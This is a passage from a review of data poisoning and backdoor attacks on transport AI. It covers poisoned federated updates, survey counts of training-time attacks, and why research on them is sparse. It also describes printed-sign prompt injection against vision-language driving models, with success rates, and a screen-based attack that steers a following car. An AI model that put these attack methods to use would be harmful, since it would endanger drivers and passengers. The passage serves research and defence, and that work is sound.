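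The survey presents this as a case study, but it is a scenario with no trained network, success rate or measured delay. The survey also notes that backdoor threats have so far appeared only in academic research. At a real junction, the signal's minimum green times might limit the damage, and a camera or loop detector outside the attacker's control could reveal the queue.

### Why any vehicle can alter a federated model

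In most of these attacks, the attacker first has to gain access to the training data. Federated learning makes this easier because every participating vehicle can change the shared model. Yang and colleagues list poisoned updates in federated learning as a typical route for an attacker with only partial access to a model.

In the simplest version, the server adds the average of the vehicles' updates to the current parameters:

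θ(new) = θ + (1/m) · (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)

Here m is the number of vehicles in the round and u_k is the update from vehicle k. Since the server never receives the recordings behind an update, a malicious vehicle can train on false labels, or skip training and send arbitrary numbers. If the size of updates isn't limited, one vehicle can outweigh all the others by sending a very large update.

What an attacker can do therefore depends largely on the server's rule for combining updates. In an invented example, nine honest vehicles send changes to one parameter that range from 0.8 to 1.2 and average 1. The table shows the combined change under four rules with no attacker, with one attacker who sends −41, and with three attackers who each send −2.

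| Rule for combining updates (all figures invented) | No attacker | One sends −41 | Three send −2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | −3.20 | 0.25 |
| Average, with each update limited to between −2 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Average, leaving out the highest and lowest | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Median (the middle value) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Taking a simple average of the vehicles' updates lets a single attacker control the result. Limiting the size of each update prevents this, but several attackers can still shift the result together by staying within the limit. The median resists attack best, until attackers are in the majority.

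Using the median can also discard legitimate updates. Vehicles in a snowy region may send updates that differ greatly from the rest because the roads there are different, and a rule that discards unusual updates would discard what those vehicles have learned about snow. Some federated systems also encrypt individual updates so that the server can access only their sum. This protects drivers' privacy but prevents the server from calculating a median or looking for a suspicious vehicle.

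Even when only a small share of a fleet is malicious, many training rounds can also include at least one malicious vehicle. Suppose 1% of a fleet of 10,000 is malicious and the server picks 100 vehicles at random for each round. The chance that a round includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who can register fake vehicles could raise that chance further.

An attacker could target the misbehaviour detector, a model that checks V2X messages for signs of falsification, such as a reported position the car could not have reached. Vehicles could train such a detector together, each using the messages it has received. A malicious participant could label one kind of false message as genuine, so that the shared detector learns to accept it. The attacker would then send such messages to other vehicles.

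The change might barely lower overall accuracy. If the chosen kind of falsification makes up 2% of the test messages, a detector that misses all of those messages loses at most two percentage points. An operator would have to know about each kind in advance and test the detector on it separately.

It is hard to judge how well such attacks work on real fleets. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists federated learning and reinforcement learning among the kinds of model that few poisoning studies in transport have covered. Results from other fields transfer only in part, because cars join and leave training rounds as their connections change, and neighbouring cars often record the same scene. Overlapping recordings might help a server detect a false update, but they could also let several compromised cars on one street appear to confirm each other's false updates independently.

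## How rare these attacks are, and how the answer depends on what is counted

Attacks that corrupt a model's training make up between about 2% and 23% of the published attacks on driving and transport systems, depending on the survey. The range is wide mainly because researchers include different papers and define "poisoning" differently. Nobody appears to have set out specifically to count poisoning research in transport, and the numbers of papers are so small that reclassifying one can double a result.

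### Two counts of attacks on driving systems

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveys 53 papers on the security of AI in driving systems. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. Of the 53 papers, 48 present attacks. The table of attacks has 54 entries because a paper that attacks several components, such as the camera software and the lidar software, gets an entry for each.

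In 34 of the 54 entries (63.0%), the attacker changes something in the car's surroundings, for example by putting a sticker on a sign. In 15 (27.8%), the attacker interferes with a sensor. Only six (11.1%) require access to the driving software, the computer it runs on or the systems on which developers build it. Shen and colleagues name four papers in connection with these six entries. Three describe attacks that use malware, remote hacking or compromised software modules inside the vehicle. The fourth describes the billboard backdoor of Liu and colleagues, which is the only attack on training identified in the discussion and accounts for one of the 54 entries (1.9%).

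Shen and colleagues compare their 11.1% with figures from earlier surveys of two neighbouring fields. Attacks through software or communication channels made up 53.8% of the attack papers on drones and 52.9% of those on speech and speaker recognition. These figures include attacks that don't require tampering with a model's training, such as those on the link between a drone and its ground station, on the drone's video feed, and on the telephone networks and audio files that carry speech. Shen and colleagues give no separate figure for backdoors in either field, so the comparison doesn't show that poisoning is more common there.

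The figure for driving also depends on which papers the survey covered. It included every paper from leading venues in security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics from 2017 to 2021, plus a few well-known papers from elsewhere. It excluded attacks that alter digital inputs if the paper did not explain how this could happen to a real car. It also excluded attacks on algorithms that representative driving systems do not use, such as general image classifiers. BadNets is not on the list, although Gu and colleagues photographed a real sticker on a real stop sign. The backdoored traffic-smoothing car, which appeared in a security journal in 2021, is not on the list either. The lane-detection backdoor of Han and colleagues came out in 2022, after the main search period.

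*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter test, keeping a paper only if it attacked a deep learning model and reported that the whole vehicle, real or simulated, then failed, for example by crashing or leaving its lane. A search of three databases for work from January 2017 to January 2024 found 9,748 papers. Filtering by venue left 1,125, reading the titles left 83, and reading the abstracts left 30. Following citations raised the number to 50, and reading those papers in full reduced it to 21.

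The first of these numbers, 9,748, comes from a deliberately broad search. The terms included "space", "delivery" and "construction" because the researchers wanted a wide range of results that they could sort by hand. Since the total doesn't count attacks on vehicles, dividing the number of poisoning papers by it would produce a tiny, meaningless percentage.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list three of the 21 papers (14%) as training-time attacks: the billboard backdoor, the traffic-smoothing car, and a 2021 paper by Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli. According to their own summary, however, Piazzesi and colleagues tampered with a driving agent that had already been trained, changing its neurons and weights, and also altered its input images. Liu and colleagues also started from a trained network, but they planted their backdoor by retraining it. On a strict reading, then, two of the 21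 papers (9.5%) involve corrupted training.

Requiring a vehicle-level failure excludes much poisoning research, because most researchers test their backdoors on stored data. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, for example, dropped the only two studies they had found on autonomous ships, one of them on clean-label poisoning, because neither ran a real or simulated vessel. They also left out the lane-detection backdoor, although it sent a test vehicle into roadside trees, because it appeared at a multimedia conference and they had removed multimedia venues from their search results.

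The breakdown by component shows this effect most clearly. Thirteen of the survey's 21 papers attack perception, and none of them involves poisoning, even though much of the research on backdoors has targeted perception models for signs, lanes and laser scans. Seven papers attack end-to-end models, including the billboard backdoor. The remaining paper, on the traffic-smoothing car, is the only one that attacks prediction or planning.

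The same rule also removes many evasion papers, which often show nothing beyond a misread image. So it lowers the number of poisoning papers without necessarily lowering their share.

### Recounting the broadest survey

Wang and colleagues' survey of poisoning in transport covers the widest range of systems, from satellite navigation to charging stations for electric cars. It also uses the word "poisoning" most broadly, for attacks on live inputs as well as on training data. Of the 22 rows in its three tables, on vehicles, V2X messages and infrastructure, three are labeled "training", two "training or real-time decision", and six "real-time decision". The other eleven are marked as not applicable.

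By these labels, training is at least a possible target in five of 22 rows (23%), or in five of the 11 rows that name a stage (45%). It isn't obvious which denominator to use, because the mark in the other 11 rows covers different situations. A signal on a fixed timetable has no trained model, so the question of stage doesn't apply to it. But the same mark is used for an attack that misleads a car's positioning system with false satellite signals, which clearly happens while the car is driving.

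Several labels also do not fit the works in their rows, judging by the survey's descriptions and the works' titles. The table lists the five rows labelled wholly or partly as training, and two others that probably should have been.

| Row in the survey | Stage in the survey | What the cited works do | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera spoofing | Training | Shine light into a camera; show altered stop signs to a detector | Live input |
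| False data sent to vehicles near roadside units | Training | Falsify messages, for example to disturb merging on a ramp | Live input |
| Attacks on collected or stored data | Training | Mostly invent traffic or spread false reports; one falsifies location records | Live input, with one arguable case |
| Signals that use messages from vehicles | Training or real time | Send the signals false messages | Live input |
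| Traffic estimation and forecasting | Training or real time | One poisons fitted models; two mislead forecasters through their inputs | One attack on training |
| Trajectory planning | Real time | Put small shapes or logos in the corners of images to push the car off its path | Probably a backdoor |
| Vehicle control | Real time | Plant a backdoor in the traffic-smoothing car | Attack on training |

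None of the three rows labelled "training" clearly belongs under that label. The camera row is the oddest, since the survey classes dazzling a camera as an attack on training labels, though it changes neither a label nor a model. Conversely, the survey labels the vehicle-control row "real-time decision", though it contains one of the best-documented backdoors in transport, possibly because the attacker activates the backdoor in real time by driving in a certain way.

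After these corrections, two rows contain a definite attack on training and two more contain a possible one, so the total falls from five to between two and four. More strikingly, only two of the original five rows remain.

Counting rows is also unreliable, since some rows hold a single paper and one holds six. The tables cite 42 different publications, including a newspaper article on whether someone had hacked New York's traffic lights. Two of the 42 (5%) describe attacks that definitely corrupt training: the attack on queue estimates and vehicle classification, and the backdoor in the traffic-smoothing car. Including the two possible cases brings the total to four (10%).

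The first possible case is the attack in the trajectory-planning row. Wang and colleagues describe shapes such as squares and Apple logos as "triggers", which suggests a backdoor, but the publication they cite for the attack is a survey. The second is an attack in which Zhao and colleagues (2021) falsified people's location records to distort statistics about how a population moves. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2022) include it in their general survey of attacks on training, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence*. In tests on six sets of location records, with less than 20% of the data poisoned, it distorted the results more than two simpler methods did. It belongs in a narrow count only if a summary of many people's trips counts as a learned model rather than just a statistic.

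The text of the transport survey also mentions two training-time papers that its tables omit. Jiang and colleagues (2020) added adversarial traffic signs to a vision system's training data, and Chow and Liu (2021) studied the poisoning of perception models in federated learning. Including both gives four to six publications out of 44, or 9 to 14%. Wang and colleagues themselves call backdoors rare in transport, and the only example they cite there is the traffic-smoothing car.

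Even researchers who reserve "poisoning" for attacks on training define it differently. Ramirez and colleagues describe it as an attack that lowers a model's overall accuracy, which fits availability poisoning but not backdoors. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define it as planting data that later works as a trigger, which fits only backdoors. Taken literally, the first definition would exclude almost every attack on driving models, and the second would exclude the attack on queue estimates.

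Misfiled papers also appear outside transport. Ramirez and colleagues list six poisoning attacks from 2019 to 2021 in a table, but one of them is an evasion attack that changes a single pixel to make a network misclassify an image.

### How close the attacks come to real cars

Another way to count is by how realistic the tests were. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, propose four levels of concreteness:

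- Level I: researchers attack an algorithm that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
- Level II: they attack it on a relevant task such as recognising traffic signs.
- Level III: they also show that the weakness exists in a vehicle or a similar test platform.
- Level IV: someone reports the weakness in a vehicle on the road.

Their table of poisoning attacks has six rows covering seven papers. Five rows are at level II, one is at level III, and none is at level IV. The level III row covers lane detection and is rated higher because the researchers used a small test vehicle. Four rows cover backdoors. The other two cover an attack that makes traffic-sign recognition less accurate and one that leads a vehicle to choose a poor route.

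This table cannot be used to estimate a share, because Fernández Llorca and colleagues picked the papers as examples and call the table a selection. A matching table for evasion has seven rows, two of which describe incidents that were probably accidents, not attacks. The six rows for poisoning and the five remaining rows for evasion show only that the authors wanted examples of both, not that poisoning is more common.

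The levels are still useful for comparing papers. The backdoor in the traffic-smoothing car is at level II, although it caused simulated crashes and traffic jams, so a simulator evidently does not count as a test platform. By that standard, the billboard backdoor and the two-car manoeuvre of Chen and colleagues would also be at level II. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues accepted failures in simulation, so a paper can meet their standard for realism and still fall in the lower half of this scale.

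### What signs, shared training and false messages do to the count

Two of the six rows in the table by Fernández Llorca and colleagues cover traffic signs. These rows could arguably be left out, because a method such as VillainNet works almost unchanged on general images. If papers are classified by method instead of dataset, it counts as research on image classifiers rather than transport. Including every backdoor paper that uses a sign dataset would probably add many papers, but none of these surveys reports how many.

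Federated learning raises a similar question about what makes a paper a transport paper. The tables by Wang and colleagues have no row for poisoning a federated model, and the one such paper by Chow and Liu appears only in the text. General work on the subject is easier to find. Ramirez and colleagues describe a defence for models that many participants train together, which its designers tested on handwritten digits and records of network intrusions. A carmaker could use it for a fleet, but the experiments did not involve vehicles. If researchers called the participants "vehicles" but still trained on handwritten digits, a count based on the stated application would include their paper, while one that requires transport data would not.

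Including false data injection changes the count by far the most. Wang and colleagues use "poisoning" broadly, to cover a misleading patch on the back of a truck, false lidar signals and forged messages to a traffic light. Under this definition, the collection by Shen and colleagues would contain roughly 54 poisoning attacks instead of one.

| Survey | What it contains | Main condition for inclusion | Attacks on training | Poisoning in the broad sense |
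|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 54 attack entries, mostly 2017–2021 | A realistic attack on AI of a kind that driving systems use | 1 (1.9%) | Nearly all |
| Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues | 21 papers, January 2017 to January 2024 | A whole vehicle fails | 2 (9.5%) | All or nearly all |
| Wang and colleagues | 42 publications in three tables | An attack on transport data, live or stored | 2 to 4 (5–10%) | All |
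| Fernández Llorca and colleagues | 7 papers in six rows | Chosen as examples of poisoning | All, by selection | All |

The surveys overlap, so adding up their figures for attacks on training would count some papers more than once. The billboard backdoor is in two of the surveys and the traffic-smoothing car is in three. Together, the four surveys cite only about ten different papers that present attacks on the training of a transport model.

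The surveys also do not cover all of transport. Shen and colleagues looked only at driving. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues required a word for autonomy and a word for vehicles in each paper's title, abstract or keywords, and a study of queue lengths or traffic forecasts may well use neither. Both counts were therefore unlikely to include attacks on traffic management. Wang and colleagues do include them, but describe no systematic search, so it is hard to tell whether gaps in their tables reflect gaps in the research.

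### Few papers, or a small share of papers?

A low number of poisoning papers can mean that researchers avoid poisoning, or that they have done little work of any kind on the system. The collection by Shen and colleagues contains no poisoning or evasion attacks on prediction or planning models, so the gap is not specific to poisoning. In the collection by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the only attack on prediction or planning is a backdoor, so poisoning has a 100% share based on one paper.

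Most of the research was also recent when Shen and colleagues surveyed it, with 85% of the papers in their collection published after 2019. Attacks made up 85.7% of the entries and defences 14.3%. None of the nine defences in their table is aimed at backdoors. They are mostly meant to detect or withstand false objects, altered images and tampered sensor signals.

With totals this small, percentages look more precise than they are. In the collection of 21, one paper more or less changes the share by almost five percentage points. Adding the missing lane-detection backdoor paper, for instance, would raise the share from 9.5% to 13.6%.

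Image classification is the natural field to compare with transport, but no published count seems to apply the same rules to both. The survey by Ramirez and colleagues covers attacks on classifiers and leaves out regression models, which predict quantities such as speed or flow, so it excludes most traffic forecasters. The survey by Cinà and colleagues covers 15 years of poisoning attacks and defences, mainly in computer vision, but it was not designed to compare fields.

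A fair comparison of poisoning in transport and image classification would need to use the same years, venues and definition of poisoning for both. It would also need a rule for sign classifiers, which belong to both fields, and a count of all other attacks in each. Without that count, nobody can say whether poisoning makes up a smaller share of attacks in transport. It is less doubtful that transport has fewer papers on poisoning. Wang and colleagues note that poisoning is already well studied in cybersecurity and that existing reviews of it are about computer vision. However, there is no count from which to calculate a ratio between the two fields.

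There is no full count of transport papers from 2025 and 2026 either, because the most recent of these systematic searches stopped in January 2024. At least eight papers from those two years describe attacks on the training of a transport model. Five are from 2025: VillainNet, the two-car manoeuvre, the reflection backdoor, an attack on lane detection, and the attack that steers a lane-change detector towards a chosen target. The other three are from 2026: the lidar attack *Mirage*, the vanishing-rider attack *BadDreamer*, and the backdoor that combines graffiti with a translated question.

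Eight is a minimum, and it doesn't establish what share of attack research these papers make up, because evasion research has continued too. It is still notable compared with the two papers that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found for the previous seven years. But a new search under their rule would probably add only one of the eight, because only the two-car manoeuvre made a vehicle fail in a closed-loop test.

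## Why researchers have studied them less than attacks on image classifiers

Nobody seems to have asked researchers why they choose one attack over another, so any explanation for the small number of transport papers has to be inferred from what they published. Plausible explanations involve the available tools, the cost of experiments, the gap between a model's error and a car's behaviour, the many transport systems that don't learn, the appeal of attacks that don't tamper with training, and the separation between research communities.

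Some of these reasons apply just as much to evasion attacks on vehicles, so they might explain why transport has fewer poisoning papers than image classification, but not why poisoning is such a small part of the attacks on driving. The appeal of evasion might explain that small share. It doesn't explain the gap between the two fields, because evasion is also the easier attack on an image classifier.

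### Tools made for small, labelled images

Researchers can download most of what they need to test a backdoor on an image classifier. *BackdoorBench* (2024) offers shared code for 16 attacks and 27 defences. Its developers built it because earlier work was hard to reproduce and its settings varied too much for reliable comparisons. One evaluation covers 12 attacks, 16 defences, five poisoning rates, four datasets and four network designs, or 15,360 combinations. Tests on this scale are feasible largely because the images are small and each has a single label.

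Three of the four datasets contain general pictures, and the other is the German traffic-sign dataset that VillainNet also used, so the standard tools already cover one transport task. If researchers tend to study the tasks their tools support, there should be many backdoor papers on traffic signs and few on lane detection, forecasting or path planning, and this is roughly the case.

Much of this work uses traffic signs as just another set of images. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) tunes its defences on CIFAR-10, a general image dataset, then applies them unchanged to the signs as a more realistic test. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also uses both datasets. One of the detectors in that paper checks which class a suspect model predicts most often, so, like Neural Cleanse, it works only on classifiers.

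Attacks on language-based driving models appeared before the tools for studying them, so missing tools were not the decisive obstacle to this research. Ni and colleagues published their balloon backdoor in 2024, and the reflection backdoor followed in May 2025. *BackdoorVLM*, a benchmark for backdoors in vision-language models, came out that November and cites the balloon attack. A benchmark may even result from research activity, since there is little point in building one before there are several attacks to compare.

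A lack of shared tools may limit how many papers follow the first one on an attack. A determined team can write its own code for a first attack, but later teams need shared code and data to produce comparable results quickly. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence only shows which datasets researchers use, and they might have chosen the same ones for other reasons.

### Expensive vehicles and missing code

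Shen and colleagues cite a price of about $250,000 for one research vehicle. A team also needs somewhere to drive it, engineers to prepare it, and a way to keep people safe during an attack meant to cause a crash. Simulation is much cheaper, but researchers still have to modify the simulator to, for example, put an altered sign beside the road or falsify a sensor signal.

Researchers often can't reuse earlier work. Of 34 papers on driving from security conferences, only seven had public code, compared with more than half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences. Among papers on sensor attacks, one in 12 did. Security researchers seem willing to share, since half of their papers on speech recognition came with code. Shen and colleagues suggest that driving attacks are harder to share because they use so many kinds of hardware, whereas attacks on speech systems nearly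 all use sound.

By that reasoning, code for a backdoor should be easier to release than code for a laser attack, because planting a backdoor takes only data and computing time. The sample contains only one backdoor, which is too few to confirm this.

The price of a vehicle helps explain why there are few road tests, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of poisoning papers, because most published attacks did not need a vehicle. Shen and colleagues name only three papers that tested a whole driving system on a real vehicle, and eight that did so in simulation. Most of the others tested a single component. Researchers can test a poisoned model the same way, and many have, using public recordings.

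Repeated training is an obstacle more specific to poisoning. Researchers studying evasion can try hundreds of stickers on one downloaded model, but those studying poisoning usually have to train a new model for each trigger and poisoning rate. For the vanishing-rider attack, Shuai and colleagues trained their world model separately on clean data and at two poisoning rates, using eight graphics processors and 28,130 short video clips. Many university groups could do this, but it is far more work than poisoning a classifier of small images. No survey has measured how often the extra work deters researchers.

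### Errors that the rest of the car absorbs

A car's software includes a tracker that follows each detected object across camera frames and remembers it for a while if the detector misses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that an attack aimed only at the detector needs a success rate above 98% to affect the tracking, a rate no existing attack had achieved.

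The figure is so high because the attack has to hide the object in many frames in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that a tracker forgets an object after missing it for 60 consecutive frames (two seconds of video at 30 frames a second). If an attack hides the object in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, its chance of succeeding in any given 60 frames in a row is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. At 98%, the chance is still about 30%. Real detectors tend to miss an object several times in a row, which would help the attacker.

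Shen and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulator with three well-known evasion attacks that hide stop signs. They tried 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. Over the 50 consecutive frames where each attack worked best, one hid the sign from the detector nearly every time in all conditions, and the other two did so every time at 10 mph. Yet the first attack made the car cross the stop line only at 10 mph, and the other two never did. The tracker had usually registered the sign before the attack began to work. To check the simulator, the researchers compared its detections for one of the attacks with those from 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75.

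Other studies also found that fooling a model does not always affect the car. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks that hide objects from detectors and identified limitations that keep the attacks from having much effect on the whole system. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite a study in which attacks failed to affect the vehicle largely because the attack designers had ignored its physical properties, such as how fast it can brake or steer and where its sensors are.

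This can't have discouraged poisoning research much, since leading conferences evidently published many attacks on driving systems without a whole-system test. Shen and colleagues found such tests for only 25.4% of the driving attacks and defences they reviewed, and for 7.4% of those on camera-based object detection, the most popular target. Drone and speech researchers seem to expect whole-system tests, which the same review reports in 100% of drone attack papers and 94% of those on speech.

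Reviewers might be stricter about poisoning than about attacks on image classifiers. They may accept a sticker on a sign as a realistic threat but want more evidence that an attacker could access a carmaker's training data. This is conjecture, and testing it would require data on rejected papers.

The 98% figure isn't a fixed limit on attacks either. Jia and colleagues designed an attack that fools the detector in order to mislead the tracker. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time after altering three frames on average, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. A backdoor's designer could also account for the tracker, for example by choosing a trigger that works from far away, before the car has registered the object.

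### Systems with little training to corrupt

An image classifier always has training data, but many transport systems work by fixed rules or calculate an answer from current readings. Many of the targets in the transport survey by Wang and colleagues are the dynamics of automated vehicles, the plans that keep a group of vehicles driving together, or the control algorithms of traffic signals. An attacker can feed these systems false data but usually can't poison them.

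The survey describes the systems that researchers have attacked, which may not be typical of those on the road. No one appears to have surveyed road authorities and carmakers to find out how many of their systems learn from data. Researchers may also choose simple systems because they are easier to analyse. When a transport model does learn from data, physical limits on its outputs can stop the usual gradient methods for designing poisoned data from working.

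Perception is the clearest counterexample to the idea that a lack of training data is the main obstacle to poisoning. Camera and lidar perception relies heavily on learned models, and more than 86% of the work that Shen and colleagues reviewed targets perception. Yet the only backdoor they identify is the billboard attack, which targets an end-to-end driving model.

The explanation works better for traffic signals, positioning and path planning in earlier driving systems. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry mostly used systems with separate modules, partly because engineers could add fixed safety rules to them, and used end-to-end models only for demonstration. They attributed the lack of attacks on prediction and planning to the fact that an attacker can reach a camera directly, but a planner only through the outputs of other components. This limited access would discourage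 evasion as well as poisoning.

### Attacks that leave training alone

Evasion attacks do not require access to training data, and researchers can easily demonstrate them by showing a trained model an altered sign and recording the mistake. Wang and colleagues find that most attacks in transport happen while a system is making decisions, not while it is training.

Researchers have some data on how often each kind of attack would be possible. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could access. Only 4.7% described a system in which an outsider could reach both the training data and the live inputs, as a typical backdoor requires. The figure was 34.6% for evasion by an attacker who can submit inputs and see the outputs but can't see inside the model.

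Evasion attacks lose this advantage if the attacker needs to know the model's parameters. Only 4.1% of survey respondents described a system open to such attacks, and Shen and colleagues found that two-thirds of the published attacks on driving assume complete knowledge of the system. So most of these researchers assumed access about as rare as a backdoor needs. The comparison is rough because the survey asked whether outsiders may submit data, while anyone can put a sticker on a sign without permission. Also, only about 9% of the respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers.

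Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) also said they fine-tuned third-party models, which may already contain a backdoor, so counting only respondents with exposed training data understates the opportunities for attack.

Researchers normally attack their own copy of a model, so they already have access to its training data. Limited access to training data in industry would influence which attacks they study only if they or their reviewers cared about realism. Grosse and colleagues conclude that academic work is often too generous to the attacker, which suggests that many researchers study attacks even when they are unrealistic.

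The explanation also does little to account for the difference between transport and image classification. It would need another premise, such as that transport researchers care more about what an attacker could do in the street, and that premise is conjecture.

### Different conferences and different words

Transport engineers and security researchers may not read enough of each other's work. The systematic search by Shen and colleagues, for example, did not cover transport journals, where the attack on queue estimates appeared in traffic-engineering terms. A security researcher could easily miss it, and a transport engineer who looks up "data poisoning" may find mostly work on satellite-navigation spoofing.

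Even researchers who all work on AI seem to publish in different places. Of the 15 papers that Shen and colleagues list as using attacks on sensors, two came from vision conferences and one from a machine learning conference, so people who build laser or radio equipment evidently publish mostly elsewhere. The collection has too few examples of poisoning for a similar breakdown.

The transport survey by Wang and colleagues is evidence that ideas from security research do reach transport researchers. It takes its two-level formulation of poisoning from the security literature and cites reviews of attacks on image models. It also urges transport researchers to learn from security work on backdoors, which suggests that Wang and colleagues think too few do so.

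Transport papers on these attacks are harder to find and count because they use different terms. The difference in terms may also lead researchers to write fewer such papers, by keeping them unaware of work on backdoors, but this is conjecture. A citation study could help test it. If transport papers on false data regularly cite work on backdoors but rarely test a backdoor, lack of awareness is a poor explanation.

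### What the growth of 2025 and 2026 suggests

At least eight papers from 2025 and 2026 attack the training of a transport model, and several of these target kinds of model that were new to driving. A good explanation of the earlier shortage should also account for this increase, so the increase offers a limited test of the possible explanations. Part of it may reflect growth in the whole field. Shen and colleagues had already described research on the security of driving AI as growing exponentially since 2019, with nearly all of it on other attacks.

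The newer work relies heavily on models and data that other people have released. Shuai and colleagues started from a published world model and used the public nuScenes recordings. In their graffiti attack, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned existing language-based driving models and used an image generator to paint the graffiti, so nobody had to touch a wall. They also kept the original weights W₀ fixed and trained only a small correction:

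W = W₀ + B·A

If W₀ is a d-by-k table of numbers, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is small. In a hypothetical layer where d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the attacker trains 131,072 numbers, which is less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀. Planting a backdoor in a large model therefore takes far fewer computing resources.

These examples support the argument about tools if it is broadened to include free pretrained models and public recordings, which seem to matter more than benchmarks made specifically for backdoors. The examples also suggest that the price of a vehicle was not the main obstacle, because researchers increased their output mostly without using one.

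The timing of the research, at least, also supports the argument about systems that don't learn. Researchers started to plant backdoors in learned models once those models began to predict video or give driving advice. Something similar is happening outside driving. *When the World Lies* (2026) presents two backdoors for world models that guide controllers, one for controllers that learn from the model's predictions and one for those that use the model to plan. The experiments added the trigger, a red patch by default, to the images digitally and did not test a printed one.

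The need for whole-system tests is a weak explanation for why there has been less research on these attacks. If it had been holding researchers back, the growth in research should have come with more such tests, but only one of the eight papers reported a vehicle failing in closed loop, and that vehicle was simulated.

| Explanation | Does it fit the recent growth? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
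| Tools made for small, labelled images | Partly: free models helped, but attacks came before the benchmark | Good data on which datasets researchers use; their reasons are conjecture |
| Expensive vehicles, missing code | Poorly for vehicles; unclear for code | Data on prices and code, almost none of it about poisoning |
| Errors that the car absorbs | Poorly | Good data on the gap between model and car; none that it deters researchers |
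| Few systems that learn | Yes | No count of deployed systems; fails for perception |
| Evasion needs less access | Only where victims use outside models | Survey data, mostly from other industries |
| Separate research communities | No clear prediction | Mostly conjecture |

Evasion research has moved to the new models as well. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), an evasion paper, cites at least seven works whose titles suggest evasion attacks on driving models of this type, and two on backdoors. Evasion papers tend to cite other evasion papers, so the ratio is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that researchers now study poisoning as much as evasion.

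## What an attacker would gain by corrupting the training

The small number of papers on poisoning transport models reflects what researchers chose to study, and doesn't show that attackers have little reason to do it. A researcher needs public data, a safe experiment and a result that reviewers consider new, while an attacker may want to make money, take revenge or cause a traffic jam. Grosse and colleagues found that researchers also tend to assume attackers have more access than real systems usually allow.

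The number of papers on an attack can overstate or understate how often it happens. Residents were already feeding false reports to navigation apps in 2014, without the help of any research. Evasion attacks dominate the literature on vehicles, yet Fernández Llorca and colleagues treat the real-world failures of vehicle vision systems that they know of as probable accidents. Still, because security researchers try to anticipate real attackers, a shortage of papers on an attack is weak evidence that attackers have little incentive to use it.

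According to Wang and colleagues, someone might attack a transport system to disrupt traffic, steal data, extort money, cheat a toll system, spread fear or damage the economy. An attacker could pursue any of these goals without touching a model's training, so the incentive to poison it depends on how poisoning compares with the other methods.

### Cheaper ways to mislead a vehicle

Satellite-navigation spoofing needs a transmitter near the victim and takes effect while the attacker is broadcasting. Wang and colleagues call it a long-recognised high threat. They also cite 2020 work in which Shen and colleagues defeated a navigation system that combined several sensors, an approach designers had hoped would make it robust.

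Altering what a camera sees can be even cheaper. *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways* (Laskov, 2026) describes two attacks from a recent survey, one using a flashlight to make a 30 km/h sign read as 80 and the other using a T-shirt print to hide the person wearing it. But a car that misses a covered stop sign can still detect cross traffic and brake, as *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) points out.

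If a driving model understands language, an attacker can also give it a written instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed signs that make such a model give the wrong driving command. The attacker must know the model's task and standing instructions and be able to send it test images, but does not need access to its parameters or training data. A program searches for effective wording and then adjusts the sign's appearance.

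Small changes in a sign's appearance could change how the driving system DriveLM responded. At a crossing with pedestrians, it ignored a sign reading "Proceed" in black on neon green, but obeyed it in yellow on a darker green. An attacker without the optimisation software would still have had a good chance of making DriveLM proceed. With GPT as the underlying model, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 84% after the software had also optimised the colours.

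Burbano and colleagues also printed their signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle whose path another vehicle blocked. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly gave the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The signs were less effective against another model, InternVL, which gave the wrong command in 17.4% of cases without a sign, 54.3% with a sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with one beside it. GPT-4o's output even included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the conclusion that the sign meant it was safe.

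These percentages appear to count the model's commands in response to photographs taken by the robot, not crashes. The models were also general-purpose and had not been fine-tuned for driving. Ismail does not think the attack is necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet. Even so, stopping or misdirecting a language-based driving model takes much less work with a printed sign than with a backdoor, and the attacker can remove the sign afterwards.

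A more ambitious attacker could change where the car goes. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the victim's. The screen shows patterns that nudge the victim's steering, and a rear-facing camera lets the attacker's software check the response and switch to a stronger or weaker pattern. The attack is meant to keep the victim's car obeying traffic rules so that a passenger won't notice. In the CARLA driving simulator, it brought the car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes (87%). The researchers also tried it on a small physical car. They suggest that an attacker could divert a cash transport, a politician's vehicle or a taxi passenger who doesn't know the city.

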